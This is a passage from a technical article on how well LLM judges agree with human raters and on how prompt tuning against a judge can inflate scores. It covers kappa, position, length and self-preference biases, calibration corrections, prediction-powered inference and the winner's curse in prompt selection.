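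Tests for serious harms usually find no violations, and it is easy to conclude too much from that. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent cases is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%. The true rate could therefore be nearly 1%, or almost 10,000 violations per million replies, even if a test of 300 cases finds none. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases without a violation, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000. Teams can find violations faster by testing requests chosen to provoke them, but the violation rate on those requests doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter one.

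## How well LLM judges agree with people

There are too few user reactions to score every candidate prompt, but an LLM judge can score them all. A builder who uses one needs to know how closely its verdicts match people's.

### Measures of agreement

Exact match (EM) is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same score. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between their scores. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the judge's score on case $i$, $y_i$ for the person's, and $N$ cases,

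$$\text{EM} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } \hat{y}_i = y_i}{N}$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{|\hat{y}_1 - y_1| + |\hat{y}_2 - y_2| + \dots + |\hat{y}_N - y_N|}{N}$$

Rank correlation compares how an LLM judge and people order the cases, ignoring how far apart the scores are. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

These measures can favour different judges. Suppose staff at the electronics shop give five replies the scores 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

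| Judge | Its scores | Exact match | MAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything a 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.4 | Undefined |
| Scores one point too high | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 1 |

The judge that gives everything a 3 has the better exact match and the smaller error, but an optimiser can't use its scores to compare prompts. An optimiser using the judge that scores a point too high would still choose the right prompt. That judge's scores would be misleading only as a measure of how good the replies are in absolute terms.

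Raw agreement is also misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two raters each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Suppose staff pass 90 of 100 replies. A judge that passes every reply agrees with them 90% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. A second judge fails ten replies, five of which staff also failed. It also agrees with staff 90% of the time, but its $p_e$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is 0.44.

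*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction, reports a judge that labelled all 105 responses in a sample as faithful, while human labels marked three as inaccurate. Agreement was 97%, but kappa was zero. Three failures are too few to estimate how often the judge would miss one, so a builder would need to collect more bad outputs to measure that rate.

On a scale with several levels, plain kappa treats a one-level disagreement the same as a larger one, while weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which used a five-level scale, a judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of examples and came within one level on 98.5%. The weighted kappa was 0.84.

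A published agreement figure may also depend on which pairs it excludes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published in 2023. Exact match was between 79% and 85%, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but that explains only part of it, since 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain most of the rest, because the exact-match figure excludes every pair that the experts called a tie.

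### Disagreement among people

People who grade the same replies also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with people means little unless it is compared with agreement between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 between annotators. That difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only 90 comparisons between annotators.

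Agreement between people is a useful yardstick for an automated scorer on subjective criteria. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it the practical ceiling, but a judge can in principle exceed it. Suppose each person's score is the reply's true quality plus an independent random error, and any two people's scores correlate at 0.5. A judge that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with each person at $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 judges with a human-human kappa of 0.801. It put 27 in its top tier, and a few scored slightly above the human figure, at up to 0.813.

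The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Any large gap between them and the two judges tested therefore probably came from errors by the judges, not inconsistency among the annotators.

Some disagreement is not random error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from Thai bar exam essays. On 12 uncontested answers, the average scores of three human examiners and 26 models all fell in the same narrow band. On the contested answers, one examiner's scores fell in a different band from those of the other two. Averaging the three could produce a grade that none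 of them would defend. Agreement with "people" has a definite meaning only after someone decides which reading of the rubric is intended.

### Position and length

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with establishing LLM judges as a stand-in for human preferences and with describing the judges' biases towards answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. All three biases persist, though some are much weaker in the best models.

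Position bias is easy to measure by presenting each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Norman and colleagues found that the answer in the favoured position won 50.2% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58% from GPT-5.4 and 69% from Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly consistent across such repeats, with a reliability of 0.992.

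Verdicts can also be unstable when a judge favours neither position overall. MiniMax M2.7's favoured position won only 52% of the time in that test, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 14.7% of the model's verdicts on a different benchmark. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the win share but not in the share of changed verdicts. The share of changed verdicts is therefore more useful to anyone relying on single comparisons. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which doubles the number of judge calls.

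Studies seem to conflict on whether LLM judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. That is a large difference, but completeness was one of the grading criteria, and longer medical answers may well be more complete.

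Experiments that change only an answer's length can show whether a judge is responding to padding or to content. *When the Judge Changes* added the same harmless filler to answers and measured a length bias of 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the complete answer when the short one had lost real content. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the judge, and a builder can check it by padding and trimming a few dozen real replies. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long responses scored highly even when paired with unrelated questions.

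### Leniency

LLM judges tend to approve work they should reject. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of agents that operate a computer. Wrongful approvals outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The verdicts depended much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so judges often approved failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

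*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a more extreme case in feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Such error rates hide most of an improvement. If a new prompt raised the share of valid outputs from 50% to 60%, the share accepted by a judge that passes 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones would rise only from 85.5% to 87.6%. A builder can use some human labels to estimate the error rates and correct the judge's average for them, provided the rates don't change during tuning.

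Wahi's examples suggest that telling judges to pay closer attention may not help. In one, a judge gave a software service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1 because the service never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. In another, the code silently discarded every error, which the judge identified but praised as defensive.

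### Preference for a model's own style

A judge that ranks its own answers highly may just write good answers. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and removing the rubric made almost no difference. The comparison can't show whether the judge or the other seven were right, because the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete.

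*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested LLM judges on requirements that software can check, such as an instruction to avoid commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an output that failed a requirement if they had written it themselves. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but it made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

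Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this apparent self-preference is confusion, because a judge that answered a question wrongly often can't tell which answer is right and may pick its own by guesswork. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge picked it. This baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The models were mostly older ones, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the percentage may not hold for current judges. But the control is a good one, and Ansari and colleagues didn't use it.

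Studies disagree on whether LLM judges favour their own answers when model names are hidden. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference under blind judging on a task designed to remove differences in writing style. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, regardless of who had made it. In the medical study, self-preference was strong under blind judging and fell by 0.09 places when the judges saw the names. Differences in writing style would explain both results, since they were present in the medical answers and absent from the controlled task.

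When a builder compares two prompts using replies from the same model, any constant bonus the judge gives that model's style cancels out. The bonus can still skew the comparison if one prompt makes the replies more like the judge's own writing, or if the builder is using the scores to choose between models.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes*, errors by copies of the same Qwen model had a correlation of about 0.95, so five votes carry about as much information as one. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families, which reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

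### Which tasks suit a judge

The best LLM judges agree more closely with benchmark labels when the labels record correctness rather than preference. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness in fields such as mathematics and coding. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. On MT-Bench, which records preferences, all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Using a better model therefore made a big difference when judging correctness but little when judging preferences. Doing well on one benchmark also didn't guarantee doing well on the other, as Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench.

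*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) varied the criterion while keeping the items, judges and human raters the same. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the level among people on an objective criterion, but 58% and 66% on two subjective ones.

Agreement varies widely on tasks that need expertise. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten studies that reported kappa between judges and medical experts, and found values from 0.59 to 0.88. Agreement can vary even more between criteria within a single study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 on "Embellishes". Recognising embellishment probably takes more clinical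 judgement than noticing a missing referral, which is visible in the text. Someone who saw only the overall kappa would miss the weak agreement on "Embellishes", and an optimiser relying on these judges could make replies worse on that criterion without being detected.

A judge with the electronics shop's product facts can probably check whether a reply gives the right battery life. Whether the reply sounds warm enough is a matter of taste, so the shop would need to compare the judge's ratings with its own staff's to see whether they agree.

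### Agreement overall and choice within a question

A judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores across a whole data set even if the judge picks the wrong answer to every question. For example, the shop might have two replies to an easy question and two to a hard one.

| Question | Reply | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
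| Hard | A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four replies is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores replies to the easy question higher. But for each question, it scores the worse reply above the better one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Each question had four answers from Llama models, along with reference scores that came with the data. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The analysis splits a judge's score for answer $i$ to question $x$ into two parts,

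$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average score for that question and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far the answer lies above or below it. The reference scores split in the same way. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation between the two sets of $\varepsilon$ was only 0.27.

To see what this costs, Landesberg had the judge choose the best of the four answers and calculated

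$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best answer} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

Recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captured, was 21%. One reason is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at telling good answers apart. GPT-5.2 did better on a sample of 500 questions, with a within-question correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%.

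Asking the judge to choose the better of two answers, instead of scoring each separately, reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers per question and every pair compared, direct comparison did worse than separate scores, with a recovery of 69% against 80% for GPT-5. That test had only 40 questions. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also much higher there than the 21% in the main experiment, so neither figure is a safe guide to another product.

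A prompt optimiser depends on the same within-question signal. When it compares prompts $p$ and $q$ on the same $N$ questions, the question averages cancel:

$$\bar{S}_p - \bar{S}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(\varepsilon_{x,p} - \varepsilon_{x,q}\big)$$

The judge's ability to recognise hard questions doesn't contribute to this difference. The optimiser has one advantage over someone choosing the best answer to each question, because it averages over many questions. If the judge's errors are random, a weak signal can become clear over GEPA's 300 validation cases, though not over its minibatch of three. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards longer replies.

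A builder can test a judge for prompt tuning by having people rank several replies, from prompts that are about equally good, to each of a few dozen questions.

### Six rounds of calibration

Wahi tried to make an LLM judge agree more closely with people by improving its rubric. The judge scored the quality of code in 54 software repositories from 1 to 5.

| Round | Change | Exact match | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
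| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for similar leaks in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric changes did not improve exact match. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its rationale before its score instead of after. Exact match rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The proposed explanation is that a language model writes text in order, so a judge that gives its score first then writes reasons to fit it.

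This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The improvement over the original rubric is from 25 repositories to 28, and each figure comes from a single run. Only 15 of the 54 repositories had human labels. A model that Wahi had tuned to match the human scores labelled the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. Landesberg's results are also evidence against a general rule, because asking a judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy at picking the best answer from 39% to 35% on 300 questions. Putting the rationale first takes little effort and is worth trying, but a builder should test whether it helps on the task at hand.

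Wahi also reports that the judge reached 80% exact match on the 15 repositories used to tune it, compared with 51.9% on the full set. If those 15 are the ones with human labels, the judge matched the labels on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39 (41%). Some of that drop is surely due to overfitting, but the labels also changed from human to model-generated, and these figures don't show how much of the drop each caused. A held-out set with human labels would have separated the two effects.

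### Keeping a judge accurate

An LLM judge may stop agreeing with people over time, even if nobody changes the model. *PromptOps* calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in the cases the judge grades. Its experiment used German and English customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. Each run presented 500 conversation turns in order, and the mix of scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The system retuned the judge's prompt on a fixed schedule, using the human ratings seen so far.

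The next table shows how much prompt tuning lowered the MAE of the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, on one of the three types of stream. The figures are medians of three runs.

| Tuning method | Before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GEPA, then a search for good examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

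The judge with the rewritten rubric did better than the untuned judge before the change but worse just after it. This looks like overfitting to the earlier conversations, although the experiment doesn't prove that. Retuning restored an advantage over the original prompt in all the configurations tested, but the advantage was usually smaller than before.

Retuning earlier, once the error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, reduced the overall MAE from 0.53 to 0.47 for rubric rewriting and from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA, but it required more frequent tuning. The system also received a human rating immediately after every turn, which no real product could expect. A company could approximate this by having staff grade a small random sample each week, but it would notice a change later and with less certainty.

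Changing the model behind a judge also calls for a new check. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes such a change at Dropbox, where a judge rates a document's relevance to a search from 1 to 5. The original judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which was too expensive for the volume Dropbox needed. Its prompt worked less well on gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, so the team tuned the prompt with GEPA. For each disagreement between the judge and a human rater, the feedback text gave the size and direction of the gap, the rater's explanation and the judge's reasoning.

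Their error measure, the average squared gap from the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.83 with the hand-written prompt to 4.86 after tuning. If 100 stands for the largest possible gap of four points, the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Wang and Meyerzon conclude that the move preserved quality at a much lower cost, but they give no error for o3, so the figures show only that tuning improved the cheaper judge. They also had to stop the optimiser from copying usernames and phrases from the training examples into the prompt, and from changing the 1-to-5 scale.

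In a test on a smaller model, gemma-3-12b, a single error score combined unreadable outputs with inaccurate ratings. The original prompt produced 358 unreadable outputs out of 856, each counted as completely wrong. Tuning with MIPROv2 cut that number to nine, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. If an unreadable output counts as an error of 100, the error among the readable ones rose from about 9 to 16. The tuned prompt may have made the ratings worse, or it may have produced readable outputs for harder cases that had previously failed. Dropbox judged the model too weak for its most important uses.

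Wang and Meyerzon allowed only small changes to the o3 judge, which several other systems still relied on. People wrote short explanations of the judge's mistakes, and the team turned these into one-line rules, such as lowering the rating of documents more than a year old unless they are clearly still useful. The optimiser could choose which rules to include but couldn't rewrite the rest of the prompt.

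## Why tuning can make a calibrated score misleading

Correcting a judge's average score for its known error rates works only while those rates stay the same, and tuning a prompt against the judge can change them.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a pass-or-fail judge. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If the true share of good replies is $\theta$, the share that the judge passes is

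$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose the electronics shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of replies. The true rate is then $(0.62 + 0.8 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 - 1)$, or 60%.

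Now suppose the optimiser adds an instruction that makes replies imitate the judge's preferred wording. Just as many replies are wrong as before, but the wrong ones sound better, so specificity falls to 0.5. The judge passes $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 74%, of replies. The shop applies its old correction and gets 77%, while the true share of correct replies is still 60%.

The judge's model and prompt have not changed, and it would still give the same verdict on the same reply. Its specificity fell because specificity is an average over the bad replies the system produces, and the tuned prompt produces different ones. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores well will tend to move towards prompts whose bad replies the judge passes, as happened in a production loop that Wahi describes.

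The correction also made the false gain bigger, 17 points instead of 12. If $q_1'$ and $q_0'$ are the judge's rates on the tuned replies, the error in the corrected score is

$$\frac{\theta\,(q_1' - q_1) + (1-\theta)(q_0 - q_0')}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by it magnifies any change in the error rates, most of all for weak judges.

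This can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

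On mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ between the models was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction turned a 0.3-point lead for Gemma into an 8.9-point deficit. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each system, with intervals. For prompt tuning, that means measuring all three separately for the starting prompt and the tuned one.

### What fresh human labels repair

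The shop can fix its estimate by having staff grade a random sample of the tuned prompt's replies. They would find the specificity of 0.5, and the formula with the new rates gives $(0.74 + 0.5 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.5 - 1)$, which is 60% again.

However, the corrected estimate may be less precise than a plain average of the staff's grades. The formula uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, and then divides by a small $J$. On Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges and found none accurate enough for the corrected score to beat a plain average of the same number of human labels, even with unlimited judge scores. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

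Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any setting with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \big(Z_j - \lambda g_j\big)$$

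Here $g_j$ is the judge's verdict on reply $j$, $Z_j$ is the human label, and there are $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled replies. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones. With $\lambda = 0$, it uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the judge is, and a suitable $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

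The next table applies both methods to the shop, assuming that staff label 200 random replies from the prompt under test and the judge alone scores another 1,000. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

| Method | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 200 human labels | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.0 | ±15.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | ±5.2 | ±6.2 |

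Before tuning, the judge's extra scores narrow the margin from 6.8 points to 5.2. After tuning, they help little because the judge has become unreliable at scoring this prompt's replies, but they do no harm.

Prediction-powered inference needs no assumption about how the judge works, but it does need the labelled replies to be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones. Labelled replies from the old prompt don't meet that condition. Error-rate correction can sometimes reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when true quality changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The following table shows what the shop would report if it kept its old labels, using $\lambda = 1$.

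| What tuning did | True rate | Error-rate correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the replies, same error rates | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Only imitated the judge's wording | 60% | 77% | 72% |

Both methods fail in the second row, and the shop can't tell from judge scores alone which row it is in. Lee and colleagues justify assuming stable error rates by pointing out that evaluators usually keep the same judge and judging prompt. That argument is reasonable when the systems under test had no chance to adapt to the judge, but tuning gives them that chance.

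Fresh labels correct the reported score but don't change the prompt. The optimiser has still used its budget on wording, and if it resumes against the same judge, the judge's error rates can change again. Labelling every candidate would prevent this but would cost too much, since the twenty or so candidates that GEPA might admit in a run would need about 4,000 labels at 200 each. It is more realistic for staff to label replies from the starting prompt and the finalists, without knowing which prompt produced each reply. But if the polished wording also misleads the staff, their labels will contain the same error as the judge's verdicts.

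### Auditing the calibration of each prompt

Many judges give a score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict, and turning that score into pass or fail discards information. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keep the full score and add a check for the failure described above. Their method has three steps:

1. Label a small random sample of the starting prompt's replies and fit a function $f$ that converts a judge score into the expected human label. The function can also take the reply's length into account, which helps with judges that favour long answers.
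2. Have the judge score new replies from each prompt under comparison, apply $f$ to the scores and average the results.
3. For each of those prompts, label another 50 to 200 replies and test whether the average of $Y - f(S)$ is zero, where $Y$ is the label and $S$ the judge's score. If it isn't, refit $f$ on that prompt's own replies or refuse to report an absolute score for it.

The second step assumes that $f$ is right on average for the new prompt, and the third step tests that assumption. Landesberg and Narayan call a violation "transport failure" and distinguish it from an ordinary shift in the data. Even if customers ask the same questions as before, $f$ can go wrong because the replies have changed.

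The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena questions, five systems built on Llama models, and GPT-4.1-nano as the cheap judge. Over 50 repetitions, intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained the true average, while the calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A system with a modified system prompt passed the audit, but one that gave deliberately unhelpful replies failed because its calibrated score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not how well either matches human judgment.

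Calibration helped less with rankings. Averaged over all sample sizes, raw judge scores ranked 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores that accounted for length. A builder who only wants to know which prompt is better therefore gains less from calibration than one who has to report a quality level.

An audit of 50 replies can easily miss a serious problem. In the shop's case, a function fitted on the old replies would put the tuned prompt at about 69%, an error of nearly 9 points. A test at the 5% level would detect that error about 27% of the time with 50 labeled replies and 77% of the time with 200.

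Error-rate correction is the safer choice when the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the test data. Landesberg and Narayan compared it with their own method on about 10,000 pairs of answers. When the samples matched, their method gave intervals nine times narrower. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration sample to 30% or 70%, against about 51% in the test data, their method's estimate was off by 14 points, while error-rate correction was off by less than one.

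### The luck of the best candidate

Even with a perfect judge, a tuned prompt's score would overstate its quality, because the optimiser picks the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, with a true pass rate of 70%, and the optimiser tests each on a separate set of 100 cases. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear about 8.6 points better than it is.

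Optimisers usually test every candidate on the same cases, which reduces the effect. If those 100 cases happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, and the shared luck doesn't help any prompt to win. Only the luck that differs between prompts does. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same case, the expected overstatement for $K$ equally good prompts and $n$ cases is roughly

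$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, 1.03 for four prompts and 1.87 for twenty. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 8.6 points become 6.1. With $\rho = 0.9$, which is plausible for light rewrites of one prompt, they become 2.7. The shared luck still makes the winner's absolute score uncertain, but it cancels when the shop compares the winner with the starting prompt on the same cases.

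Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this with two quantities, the spread of true quality among the candidates, $s$, and the noise particular to each candidate, $e$. On average, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the other candidates is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

With 100 shared cases and $\rho = 0.5$, $e$ is about 3.2. If the shop's 20 prompts have a true spread of 3 points, the winner will lead the average candidate by about 8.2 points, of which 3.8 are real.

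Hu and Tang checked the model on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In some of these runs, they scored every candidate on 600 held-out cases. With 16 selection cases, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, most further rewrites made the prompt worse. Keeping only the rewrites that seem to help increases the overstatement, because a harmful rewrite is kept only when chance inflates its score.

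In a pre-registered follow-up, the final prompt's score on 16 selection cases exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 cases, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Requiring a statistical test before accepting a rewrite didn't improve the outcome, and on TREC it prevented much of the available gain.

They also ran GEPA with 16 validation cases. The next table compares the improvement estimated from its validation score with the improvement on held-out cases, both in points.

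| Task | Validation | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation cases, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. But the prompts that GEPA returned were no better on held-out cases than those from the 16-case runs, even with a larger budget, probably because the smaller validation set let it search more. The 16-case runs had built up a pool of 91 candidates by the time the 256-case runs had nine. A small validation set therefore mainly made GEPA's reported gain less accurate. It reduced MIPROv2's actual gain, which on TREC was 5.8 points with 16 cases and 11.4 with 256.

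The remedy is to score the starting and final prompts on cases not used in the search. With 64 such cases, Hu and Tang removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size is still as large as many real gains, and detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* similarly advises social scientists to keep the data for choosing a prompt separate from the data for evaluating it.

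A builder may also want to use one pool of fresh cases both to choose among several finalists and to report the result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called SIREN. It freezes the shortlist, splits the fresh pool many times, and in each split uses one part to weight the finalists and the other to evaluate them. The resulting intervals take the completed search and the shortlist as given, so they don't describe what a new run of the optimiser would achieve. They also estimate the score of a weighted random choice among the finalists. Under the default setting, a prompt that scores 0.8 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 0.7, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average and may be well below the score of its best prompt.

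The tasks in Hu and Tang's study had known answers, so luck in selection could explain the overstatement without any error by a judge. A team that relies on a judge faces both selection luck and judge error. Grading fresh cases with the same judge would remove the effect of luck, but the judge would still pass 74% of the tuned replies.

### The proxy gap and distance from the starting prompt

How far the judge's score can drift from true quality depends partly on how much tuning changes the replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents a framework for this relationship that covers prompt tuning, training a model's weights, and choosing the best of several outputs. Its results are short proofs and calculations on toy examples, with no new experiments on language models.

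A "policy" $\pi$ is the distribution of replies that a system gives to each input, and $\pi_0$ is the policy under the starting prompt. Each reply $y$ to an input $x$ has a true quality $R(x,y)$ and a score $\hat R(x,y)$. The proxy gap is the average score minus the average quality:

$$g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The shop's gap was 0.02 before tuning (62% against 60%) and 0.14 after. Wahi measures how far behaviour has moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

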